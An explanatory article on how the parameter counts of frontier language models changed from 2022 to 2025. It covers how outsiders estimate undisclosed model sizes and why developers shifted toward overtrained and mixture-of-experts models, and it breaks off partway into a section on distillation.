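# Shrinking parameter counts of frontier language models, 2022–2025

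## The record of model sizes, from GPT-3 to Llama 3.1

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its size is its number of parameters, which for several years people usually used to indicate how advanced a model was. Published sizes rose from about 100 million parameters in 2018 to 175 billion in 2020 and 540 billion in 2022. After that, leading models kept improving on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, but many of them seem to have had fewer parameters than the models they replaced.

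The trend in frontier model sizes after 2022 is uncertain because most leading companies stopped publishing them. The record since then mixes disclosed sizes, which come from the developer; reported sizes, which come from leaks and unofficial accounts; and estimated sizes, which outsiders work out from evidence such as prices and speed. Popular accounts often quote all three as if they were equally reliable.

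### Parameters, tokens and training compute

A parameter is one of the numbers in a model that training adjusts. A layer that computes 1,000 output values, each as a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs, has 1,000 × 1,000 weights, or a million parameters. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022) describes how Microsoft and Nvidia trained a model with 530 billion parameters. Smith, Patwary and colleagues count 20 bytes of memory per parameter during training, which comes to more than 10 terabytes, far more than a single chip can hold.

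A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which a model processes text. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 English words, so the 300 billion tokens on which OpenAI trained GPT-3 are roughly 225 billion words. The average length of a token varies between models. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives an average of 3.94 characters of English per token for Llama 3 and 3.17 for Llama 2, so a trillion Llama 3 tokens hold about a quarter more English text than a trillion Llama 2 tokens.

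A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, also called a sparse model, contains many sub-networks called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. Its size is therefore described by both its total parameters, which are all those it stores, and its active parameters, which are those that process any one token. For example, if a model has 5 billion parameters that every token uses, plus 16 experts of 5 billion each, and sends each token through two experts, it has 85 billion total parameters and 15 billion active ones. The gap between the two counts can be very wide. *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025) repeats rumoured figures of 288 billion active and about 2 trillion total parameters for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth.

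Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a model with N active parameters and D training tokens, the common approximation is C ≈ 6ND. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, explains where the 6 comes from. In the forward pass, each active parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations, bringing the total to about six per parameter per token. The approximation leaves out attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another, which typically accounts for less than 10% of the total in the models the paper analyses. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, it gives about 3.15 × 10²³ operations.

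Size alone is therefore a poor guide to how much compute went into training a model. A developer can use the same amount of compute to train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot of it.

### The published sizes, 2020 to 2024

The last two columns of the table are arithmetic on the figures to their left.

| Model | Parameters | Status of size | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute by 6ND (10²³ operations) |
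|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 175 billion | disclosed | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| Gopher (DeepMind, 2021) | 280 billion | disclosed | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia, 2022) | 530 billion | disclosed | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 |
| PaLM (Google, 2022) | 540 billion | disclosed | 780 billion | 1.4 | 25 |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind, 2022) | 70 billion | disclosed | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 |
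| PaLM 2 (Google, 2023) | 340 billion | reported | 3.6 trillion (reported) | 11 | 73 (if dense) |
| Llama 2 70B (Meta, 2023) | 70 billion | disclosed | 2.0 trillion | 29 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3 70B (Meta, 2024) | 70 billion | disclosed | about 15 trillion | about 214 | 63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | disclosed | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 380 |

Until early 2022, developers put most of their extra compute into parameters. GPT-3 was ten times larger than any earlier dense language model. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) gave Gopher 280 billion parameters but kept the training text at 300 billion tokens. DeepMind, at least, was not short of text, since it trained Gopher on only 12.8% of the tokens it had collected. Megatron-Turing NLG had three times the parameters of GPT-3 and was trained on slightly less text. PaLM then set the record for dense models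 of disclosed size. It had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, according to the survey *Large Language Models for Computer-Aided Design* (2025).

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) concluded that models of this kind were much too large for the compute used to train them. The paper's model, Chinchilla, outperformed Gopher with a quarter of the parameters and about the same compute budget.

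Google followed the same reasoning with PaLM 2 in May 2023. It wrote that compute-optimal scaling had made PaLM 2 smaller than PaLM but gave no parameter count, an omission that TechCrunch pointed out at the launch. CNBC, citing internal documents, reported 340 billion parameters; a Google spokesperson declined to comment. CNBC also reported that the model was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, a figure repeated in Computing's *Google's new AI training data fivefold larger than predecessors*. If both figures are right and the model is dense, PaLM 2 is 37% smaller than PaLM but used nearly three times as much training compute.

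Meta went on publishing sizes, and its papers allow a direct comparison with PaLM. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, set their 70-billion-parameter model against PaLM on six benchmarks, taking PaLM's scores from Google's own paper. Llama 2 was ahead on four. It trailed by 0.4 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and by 1.1 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. It had about an eighth of PaLM's parameters and, by the formula, took a third of the compute, so most of PaLM's extra parameters had evidently bought very little. (Meta's later Llama 3 paper gives 1.8 trillion training tokens for Llama 2 where the model's own paper gives 2.0 trillion. The table follows the model's own paper.)

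Llama 3 70B is the same size as its predecessor but was trained on more than seven times as many tokens. Meta chose the size of Llama 3.1 405B by training a series of small models, measuring which size did best at each compute budget, and extrapolating to the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations it planned to use. The extrapolation gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, very close to what Meta then built. The model scored 87.3% on MMLU, compared with 85.1% for the January 2024 version of GPT-4. It has three quarters as many parameters as PaLM but was trained with 15 times the compute.

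Meta's largest Llama model, however, grew from 65 billion parameters in early 2023 to 70 billion and then to 405 billion. The decline in disclosed sizes appears only when Meta's models are compared with the larger ones that Google, Microsoft and Nvidia built in 2022.

One widely repeated statistic makes the decline look steeper than it was. Scientific American's *Where AI Is Now* (2025), reporting on Stanford University's annual AI Index, states that the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion by 2024, a 142-fold reduction. But Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, had already scored 67.5% in 2022, which makes the reduction 18-fold. That is still a large improvement in two years, but it measures how small a model can be and still reach an old score, which doesn't show how large the best models were. According to the same index, notable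 models were still getting bigger on average.

### Two peaks

"Model sizes peaked" can mean two things, and the evidence for them differs.

Disclosed dense sizes peaked in 2022, at PaLM's 540 billion parameters. Developers published these figures themselves, so each is about as reliable as any in the field. But the series includes no OpenAI or Google models after 2022, and among the largest models in the table, Meta's are the only later ones with disclosed sizes. A company may have trained a larger dense model without disclosing it.

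Total parameters among the most capable models peaked in 2023 with GPT-4, at least until the trillion-parameter models of 2025 and 2026. This claim depends on a reported size of 1.8 trillion, which OpenAI has not confirmed. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* notes that GPT-4 was the first model whose parameter count OpenAI withheld. An earlier rumour, reported in Romero's *Size Doesn't Matter* in April 2023, put the count at 1 trillion. Unofficial accounts describe GPT-4 as a mixture-of-experts model, which would mean that the 1.8 trillion includes parameters not used for every token. The threefold increase over PaLM's 540 billion would then be misleading, because PaLM is a dense model and uses all its parameters for each token.

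The choice of which models to count can shift the peak in parameter counts or flatten it. If every published model counts, regardless of capability, the largest total parameter count passed a trillion in 2021. Hoffmann and colleagues cite two sparse Google models from that year, Switch Transformer with 1.7 trillion parameters and GLaM with 1.2 trillion. GPT-4's reported size is only about 6% above Switch Transformer's. Researchers at the time did not treat sparse totals as comparable with dense ones. Rae and colleagues observed that sparse models had reached trillions of parameters on fairly modest compute budgets. Smith and colleagues thought it unclear whether a parameter in a sparse model was worth as much as one in a dense model, and they claimed only that their own system was the largest "monolithic" model.

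PaLM probably has the most active parameters of any model in the period. GPT-4 would have to use more than 30% of its reported total on each token to exceed PaLM's 540 billion, and the rumoured share for Llama 4 Behemoth is about 14%. BizTechReports (2026) relays a broader analysis by the consultancy Omdia, in which the parameter counts of frontier models rose more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021 and have grown by around 5% a year since. By this measure, sizes levelled off after 2021 but did not fall.

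### Altman's remark of April 2023

The best-known statement that the race for size was over came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which had just stopped disclosing the sizes of its models. The Decoder reported that he spoke in April 2023, about a month after the release of GPT-4, at an MIT event called Imagination in Action. He thought the field was "at the end of the era where it's gonna be these giant models" and that developers would improve models in other ways (Meyer, 2023, in *Fortune*). He considered rapidly increasing capability more important than size, and compared the fixation on parameter counts to chip makers' race for higher clock speeds in the 1990s and 2000s, which phone buyers now hardly look at.

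Later accounts tend to drop Altman's qualification, quoted by VentureBeat, that "maybe parameter count will trend up for sure", so he was rejecting size as a yardstick more than forecasting smaller models. VentureBeat suggested a shortage of GPUs, the chips that run these models, as one possible reason for the remark. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the rival developer Cohere, offered a technical reason, saying it had emerged over the past year that "we may have made models larger than necessary". That fits the Chinchilla result and what Google did with PaLM 2 a month later. Altman gave no sizes for GPT-4 or OpenAI's planned models, so nobody outside the company could check his remark against them.

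Twenty months later, in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (2024), written for the research institute Epoch AI, Ege Erdil estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion, probably an order of magnitude fewer than GPT-4. Both figures are estimates, compared with a reported size for GPT-4. The comparison doesn't settle how well outsiders can know the size of a model whose developer will not disclose it, or why a company would choose to make its best model smaller.

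## How outsiders estimate the size of an undisclosed model

Outsiders can estimate a closed model's size from how fast it produces text, its price and which facts it has memorized. All three depend partly on the number of parameters, but also on hardware, profit margins and training choices that developers rarely disclose, so estimates for the same model can differ several-fold.

### Speed and price

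In December 2024 Erdil compared the speeds and prices of closed models on requests with short inputs.

| Model | Tokens per second for one user | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (original) | not given | $60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | at most about 55 | $30 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 100–150 | $10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 60 | $15 |

GPT-4o cost a sixth as much as the original GPT-4 and ran two to three times as fast as GPT-4 Turbo, which suggests a much smaller model. To get from there to a number of parameters takes a theory of what limits speed, which Erdil set out in *Inference economics of language models* (2025). To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory and carry out about two arithmetic operations with each. It does both at once, so the slower job sets the pace. For a dense model on one chip, this gives

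time per token = max(pN / B, 2Nb / C)

where N is the number of parameters, p the bytes each one takes up, B the bytes the chip can read per second, C the operations it can perform per second, and b the batch size, meaning the number of requests it processes together. The reading time doesn't depend on b, because the chip reads the parameters once for the whole batch. A provider can therefore add users and lower the cost per token without slowing anyone down, until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading.

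Splitting the model over more chips shortens both jobs. But the chips must then exchange partial results, typically four times in every layer of the model, and each exchange takes longer as chips are added. Every model therefore has a top speed that adding chips cannot raise. On Nvidia's H100 chips, Erdil calculates a maximum of 234 tokens per second for Llama 3 70B, 86 for PaLM and 56 for GPT-4, using GPT-4's rumoured architecture. For dense models, the time per token grows roughly with the square root of the parameter count. Google's best times for PaLM models of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds, very close to this rule. Speed is therefore an imprecise measure of size, since a dense model four times as large takes only about twice as long per token.

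Suppose, in round numbers, that GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters of one byte each and runs on sixteen H200s, a later Nvidia chip, which can together read 76.8 terabytes per second. Reading the parameters takes 23 milliseconds, so each user gets at most about 43 tokens per second. A model one eighth the size takes 3 milliseconds, which raises the limit to about 340. At $3 per chip per hour, the sixteen chips cost $48 an hour, and at GPT-4o's price the larger model would break even with about 31 simultaneous users. Adding users lowers a large model's cost per token but doesn't make it faster for each user, so GPT-4o's speed is stronger evidence of its size than its price is.

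The illustration ignores the time spent on arithmetic, exchanges between chips, and reading the stored context, as well as techniques that produce several tokens per step. If both models have 100 layers, Erdil's approximation adds 2.4 milliseconds per token for the exchanges alone. The speeds drop to about 39 and 188 tokens per second, so the smaller model is now only about five times as fast.

For the actual estimate, Erdil used a more detailed internal model at Epoch AI, again assuming H200s at $3 an hour, to calculate the possible combinations of speed and price for GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it. To run comfortably above 100 tokens per second at GPT-4o's price, a model had to be about an eighth of GPT-4's size. That gives around 200 billion total parameters, which Erdil thought could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

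Claude 3.5 Sonnet's size was harder to estimate. A very well optimized setup might have served the original GPT-4 at Sonnet's speed and price and broken even. Erdil assumed that Anthropic charged well above cost, which implies a smaller model, and noted that Sonnet hardly slowed down even with 100,000 tokens of context. The resulting estimate of around 400 billion parameters is explicitly a guess.

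Both estimates depend on a markup that nobody outside the companies knows. For a given price, a higher markup means that the model costs less to run and must be smaller. Providers of open-weight models compete to serve identical models, and Erdil found that they charged less than twice the rental cost of the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic face less of this competition.

Open-weight models make the estimates plausible. By December 2024, Mistral Large 2 (123 billion parameters) and Llama 3.3 70B (70 billion) outscored the original GPT-4 on an index of many benchmarks. A model of 200 billion parameters could therefore be that good, but this doesn't establish how large GPT-4o was.

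### The problem of sparser models

Using GPT-4 as a template is the weakest step. Shrinking GPT-4 evenly keeps its ratio of total to active parameters, but OpenAI could have changed that ratio. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model released the same month, uses only about a twentieth of its parameters for each token.

A sparse model serving a large batch still has to read nearly all of its expert parameters from memory, because different requests use different experts. If a model sends each token through 2 of 16 experts chosen at random, the formula in Erdil's paper implies that a batch of 8 requests reads about 66% of the expert parameters and a batch of 32 reads 99%. The amount of arithmetic per token depends only on the active parameters, so a sparse model can handle a much larger batch before arithmetic slows it down, and a larger batch can cover the cost of more chips.

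Suppose, in the same illustration, that OpenAI had built a model with 900 billion total parameters but no more active parameters than the 225-billion-parameter model. Reading its weights would take the same 3 milliseconds if they were spread over 64 H200s. Communication between chips would add 5.6 milliseconds, so each user would get about 117 tokens per second, which is within GPT-4o's observed range. To match the smaller model's cost per token, OpenAI would have to serve about six times as many requests at once, which is feasible for a very popular product. This estimate leaves out the extra network traffic that larger batches cause, so it shows only that speed and price don't rule out such a model.

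Erdil's margin of error, a factor of two, looks too narrow for total parameters. There is strong evidence that GPT-4o was much cheaper to run than GPT-4, but some of the saving could have come from using fewer parameters per token rather than having fewer in total.

### Estimating size from factual recall

Another approach estimates a model's size from the facts it can recall, rather than from hardware or prices. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) starts from the fact that a model can't work out the founding year of an obscure town by reasoning and has to store it. Earlier experiments suggest that models can store roughly two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so the number of rare facts a model can recall limits how small it can be.

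Li's test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. The easiest tier includes a question on the capital of Norway, the fifth has one on the year Eliot, Maine, was founded, and the seventh has one on the country where Tadekho Hill lies. Many of the harder questions are about the research field of a little-known computer scientist. Li sorted the questions with six models of increasing ability, placing each question in the tier of the first model that could answer it. A model's score, A, is its average accuracy over the seven tiers.

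On 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, the scores closely follow a straight line:

A = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(N)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Each tenfold increase in size adds 15.9 percentage points. To estimate the size of a closed model, Li measures its score and solves for N. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predict the score better than active parameters do, which makes the method a useful complement to speed and price.

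The estimates are coarse. When Li left out each open-weight model in turn and predicted its size from the others, the typical error was a factor of 1.48, and the 90% prediction interval extends a factor of 3.2 in either direction. Those figures exclude models that refused to answer unusually often or that later training had degraded. Individual errors can be much larger. For example, the method estimated DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, at 1.5 trillion. It estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion, at 2.2 trillion when the model reasons before answering and at 181 billion when it doesn't.

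The first version of the paper, in April 2026, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Two independent researchers reran the code and found two serious problems. About 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and the code raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper stated that it did not. Li subtracted a point for every wrong answer in that version, so small models that guessed a lot should have had negative scores on the hard tiers. Raising those scores to zero flattened the line relating score to size, so a high score implied a far larger model. With both problems corrected, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion. The researchers warned against treating that as its true size either, because their main finding was how easily the estimate changed.

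Li accepted the criticism, said the method could not yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models, and listed alternative scoring choices that put GPT-5.5 at 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. The revised paper drops the penalty for wrong answers and removes 89 faulty questions. It estimates GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Dropping the penalty is a reasonable way to avoid an arbitrary choice, but it doesn't make the result much less sensitive to how often a model declines to answer.

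### GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the same test

Li's revised scores allow a check on the claim that GPT-4o was far smaller than GPT-4. GPT-4 scored 68.6% and GPT-4o 65.4%. At 15.9 points per tenfold change in size, this 3.2-point gap implies that GPT-4 was only about 1.6 times as large as GPT-4o (10^(3.2/15.9)). Erdil's estimate implies that it was eight or nine times as large, which should have produced a gap of 14 or 15 points.

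Measurement error could account for some of this. If the two models' errors are independent, the 90% interval for the ratio of their sizes runs from 0.3 to 8.2, a factor of about 5.2 on either side of the central estimate. Erdil's figure is right at the edge of that interval. The same company trained both models, so their errors are probably not fully independent, which would narrow the interval.

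Refusals make the disagreement worse. A reply of "I don't know" scores zero, even if the model would have answered correctly when pressed. In the fifth tier, GPT-4o declined about 42% of the questions and answered 2% wrongly, compared with about 24% and 9% for GPT-4. GPT-4o probably declined some questions that GPT-4 would have attempted, so its score understates its recall more than GPT-4's does. Subtracting a point for each wrong answer, as Li originally did, brings both models to about 59%.

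More of the disagreement comes from GPT-4 than from GPT-4o. Li's line puts GPT-4o at about 390 billion parameters, near the top of Erdil's range, but puts GPT-4 at only about 620 billion, roughly a third of its reported 1.8 trillion. Perhaps OpenAI trained GPT-4 on too little text to fill its capacity, or the reported size is wrong. GPT-4o may also store more facts per parameter, though Li found no such improvement over time among open-weight models of a given size. The recall test is a reason to doubt that total parameters fell eightfold, but it is too imprecise to establish a smaller drop.

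### Lower bounds from memorized texts

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) tries to establish only a model's minimum size. The test uses 37 famous texts, including *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution, which almost every developer's training data will contain many times. Nikolić gave each model fragments of 4 to 24 tokens and asked for the next word. Larger models completed the fragments more accurately.

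Nikolić derives two lower bounds from these results and keeps the higher one. For the first, a statistical procedure reduces each model's 444 accuracy measurements to a single score, and a curve fitted to 19 dense open-weight models converts that score into a size. When Nikolić refitted the curve without each of those models in turn, every prediction for the omitted model was within a factor of two of its true size, so the bound is half the predicted size. The second bound is the size of the largest dense model that the target beats by a statistically significant margin. Among models of known size, about nine in ten such verdicts were correct.

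For GPT-4o, the curve gives 139 billion parameters, which implies a lower bound of 69 billion. GPT-4o also beat a dense model with 111 billion parameters, which raises the lower bound to 111 billion. This is consistent with Erdil's estimate of 200 billion and rules out only the bottom of his range.

For mixture-of-experts models, the lower bounds can be very loose. Nikolić tested 16 open-weight models of this type, and the bounds ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. If GPT-4o is also a mixture-of-experts model and its bound falls in the same range, it could have from about 130 billion to 1 trillion total parameters. Nikolić did not test GPT-4, and left out GPT-4 Turbo because of its cost, so the results can't show whether OpenAI's models shrank.

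The two memorization methods sometimes give opposite trends. From Claude 3.5 Haiku to Claude Haiku 4.5, Nikolić's bound rises from 35 to 49 billion parameters, while Li's score falls from 54.3% to 47.1%. Li attributes such declines mainly to newer models refusing more often.

### Recovering a model's width

Outsiders can exactly measure a closed model's hidden width, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. The last layer turns this list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, which usually has far more entries than the list. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains why the scores reveal the width. If the width is h, all possible sets of scores lie in a space of only h dimensions, however large the vocabulary is. Someone who collects enough sets of scores can count those dimensions with standard linear algebra.

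Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used OpenAI's public interface to work out the widths of several of its models. They found a width of 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, two older models, and recovered the whole last layer of both for under $20. They also recovered the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

An outsider who knows a model's width still needs the number of layers to estimate its size, because a standard dense model has roughly 12 × layers × width² parameters. For a mixture-of-experts model, they also need the number and size of the experts, which can't be derived from the width. The attack also requires detailed token scores, which, Nikolić notes, most commercial providers don't expose.

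### Estimates that turn into facts

Some widely quoted sizes are not based on measurement. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) tested how well language models find errors in clinical notes, and listed sizes for the models it used: about 1.76 trillion parameters for GPT-4, 200 billion for GPT-4o, 175 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 8 billion for GPT-4o-mini. The paper calls these figures estimates "mined from public articles", mostly blogs and news sites, and states that its authors "cannot vouch for their accuracy". Readers could still mistake the list for inside information, because several of the authors work at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI.

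Its figure of 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o therefore doesn't independently confirm Erdil's estimate, and its figure for Sonnet is less than half of his. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025), a later study of the same medical task, omits the caveat and describes Claude 3.5 Sonnet as "a ~175B parameter model".

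## Why models became smaller

Developers had two well-documented reasons to build smaller models after 2022. Researchers found that existing models were too large for the compute used to train them, and as the number of users grew, it became worth spending more on training to make inference cheaper. Distillation, reasoning and synthetic data probably contributed too, but there is much less evidence for their role in closed models.

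### The corrected scaling law

A developer with a fixed amount of training compute has to choose between a larger model and more training text. Researchers compare the options by their loss, a number that falls as a model gets better at predicting the next token. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and concluded that most additional compute should go into making the model larger. They found that the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27, where C is training compute. With 100 times the compute, a developer would build a model 29 times as large but train it on only 3.5 times as much text.

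Hoffmann and colleagues revisited the question at DeepMind with more than 400 models of up to about 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split of compute between parameters and training tokens in three ways. First, they trained each size of model for four different lengths and found the lowest loss at every level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each, which produced U-shaped loss curves with the best size at the bottom. Third, they fitted a formula for the loss to all the results. The exponents for size were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. With 100 times the compute, each grows roughly tenfold. This led to a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter, though *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that later scrutiny of the fit suggests a value closer to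 25.

The two groups disagreed partly because of the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models and measured some losses partway through training, when the rate was still high. A run planned to end at that point would have reached a lower loss, so short runs looked worse than they were. This distorted the comparison most at small budgets and made the best model size seem to grow faster with compute than it does. Many of their models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, so they had to extrapolate further to reach large models.

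DeepMind then tested the new rule at full scale. For Gopher's compute budget, the three methods gave a best size between 40 and 70 billion parameters, and Chinchilla is at the top of that range. It beat Gopher, which is four times as large, by 7.6 percentage points on MMLU. It did worse than Gopher on only four of MMLU's 57 subjects and four of 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a broad collection of language tests. The comparison is imperfect because DeepMind also switched to a better optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, and had only these two large runs to compare. But the gap is large and consistent with the results from the smaller models.

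Erdil points out that this correction could shrink models only once. After developers have adopted the new ratio, the optimal model size grows with compute again. Under the 20-token rule, the optimal size for PaLM's compute was about 145 billion parameters, rather than the 540 billion it had. For the compute that Meta spent on Llama 3.1 405B two years later, the optimal size was about 560 billion. If developers had just followed the rule, the largest dense models would have returned to PaLM's size by 2024.

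The correction is also a doubtful explanation for any decline after GPT-4, because OpenAI released GPT-4 a year after DeepMind published its results and may already have taken them into account.

### Overtraining

The 20-token rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. As the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, that is all it optimizes, and it leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added that cost. Processing a token at inference takes about 2N operations, so the total over a model's lifetime is

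lifetime compute = 6ND + 2N × tokens served

where the tokens served include both the users' input and the model's output. A smaller model needs more training tokens to reach the same loss, but then saves compute on every token it serves.

Working out the trade-off requires a formula for the loss. The one that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in their third method has the right form, but their coefficients were off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of points in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, which DeepMind's researchers confirmed, and that the paper had rounded the coefficients too heavily. The original fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted DeepMind's other two methods. The new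 one implies about 20:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

The first term is the loss that no model can avoid, the second comes from the model's limited size, and the third from its limited training data. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, like Chinchilla, the size term is 0.081 and the data term is 0.075. Halving the model to 35 billion parameters raises the size term to 0.104. To keep the loss the same, the data term must fall to 0.053, which requires about 3.65 trillion tokens. The table repeats the calculation with the model halved again, to 17.5 billion parameters.

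| Parameters | Training tokens for equal loss | Training compute (10²³ operations) | Tokens served before it beats the 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 | – |
| 35 billion | 3.65 trillion | 7.7 | 2.5 trillion |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 31 | 24 trillion |

Halving the parameter count once requires only 30% more training compute. The compute saved in serving makes up for this after about 2.5 trillion tokens, which a service handling 10 billion tokens a day would reach in eight months. A second halving is much less worthwhile, because it brings training compute to more than five times the original. Below about 11 billion parameters, or 15% of the original size, the size term alone exceeds the loss to be matched, so no amount of training text is enough to match it.

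Overtraining can save money well before it saves much computation, because chips often use little of their arithmetic capacity when they generate text. Sardana and colleagues assumed 50% utilization in training and 1% in generation. Under those assumptions, a compute-optimal 70-billion-parameter model that serves 2 trillion tokens needs 1.3% more operations than the most efficient model of equal quality, but costs 36% more than the cheapest one. A provider that serves large batches uses its chips better, so its savings would be smaller. The exact percentages are also uncertain because they rely on DeepMind's original coefficients.

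The same researchers trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss kept falling at the highest ratios, but more slowly than formulas fitted to ordinary ratios predict. The 35-billion-parameter model in the table has about 100 tokens per parameter, near the edge of the range that DeepMind tested. The smallest model in the table has about 1,700, well beyond that range, so it probably costs more than the table shows.

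Meta, for example, trained smaller models on more data. Sardana and colleagues note that the first Llama paper cited the lower inference cost of small models as a motivation. By Llama 3 70B, Meta was using more than ten times as many training tokens per parameter as the Chinchilla rule prescribes.

### The costs of training for too long

Heavy overtraining may make a model harder to adapt. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, saved at different points in training, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. Afterwards, it was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on standard benchmarks. In much smaller models, adding the same amount of random noise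 to the parameters did more damage the longer the model had been trained.

Later work suggests that how developers train a model matters at least as much as the amount of text they use. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute catastrophic overtraining to the falling learning rate late in training, which leaves the model more sensitive to changes in its parameters. Fine-tuning with a low learning rate preserved more of the original abilities in all four models they tested.

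A similar dispute concerns quantization, which stores parameters in fewer bits to make inference cheaper. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) found that overtrained models lose more quality when quantized, and that in extreme cases additional training makes the quantized model worse. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) argues that the learning rate accounts for most of this effect too.

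These drawbacks have probably not stopped developers of frontier models from overtraining. Springer and colleagues found the fine-tuning problem in OLMo-1B at more than 2,500 tokens per parameter, but not in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. Llama 3 70B was trained at about half that ratio.

### Mixture-of-experts models

While overtraining reduces a model's total parameter count, a mixture-of-experts design reduces only the number of active parameters. The best-documented example is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek (2024) built with 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a component called the router gives every expert a score between 0 and 1 for each token, by comparing a list of numbers representing the token with a list representing the expert. *Assembly of Experts*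 (2025) explains that the token then goes to the experts with the highest scores, which in DeepSeek-V3 means 8 out of 256. The layer adds these experts' outputs, weighted by their scores, to the output of shared experts that process every token.

If the router kept choosing the same few experts, the rest would be wasted. DeepSeek therefore adds a bonus to each expert's score when the router chooses experts. After each training step, the bonus goes down for overloaded experts and up for underused ones. The bonus does not affect how the layer weights the experts' outputs.

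DeepSeek-V3 stores 66% more parameters than Llama 3.1 405B but uses about an eleventh as many per token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the 6ND formula, less than a tenth of Llama's training compute. It nevertheless scored 88.5% on MMLU, which DeepSeek reported as the best result of any open-weight model at the time.

Experiments at Apple suggest that this pattern is general. In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained mixture-of-experts models with different shares of inactive experts. With the same training compute, sparser models reached a lower loss, and the best design had more total parameters but fewer active ones. Using fewer parameters per token leaves compute to train on more tokens, while the additional experts add capacity. Sparser models did worse on reading comprehension than denser models with the same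 loss, possibly because they do less computation per token.

Mixture-of-experts designs explain lower inference costs much better than they explain smaller stored size. Adopting the design also can't explain the change from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, because GPT-4 was reportedly already a mixture-of-experts model.

### Distillation

Distillation lets a small model learn from a larger one that the developer has already trained. In the simplest version, the large model writes training text for the small one. A developer with access to the large model's internals can also train the small model to match the probabilities that the large model gives to every possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than the single token that appears in a text.

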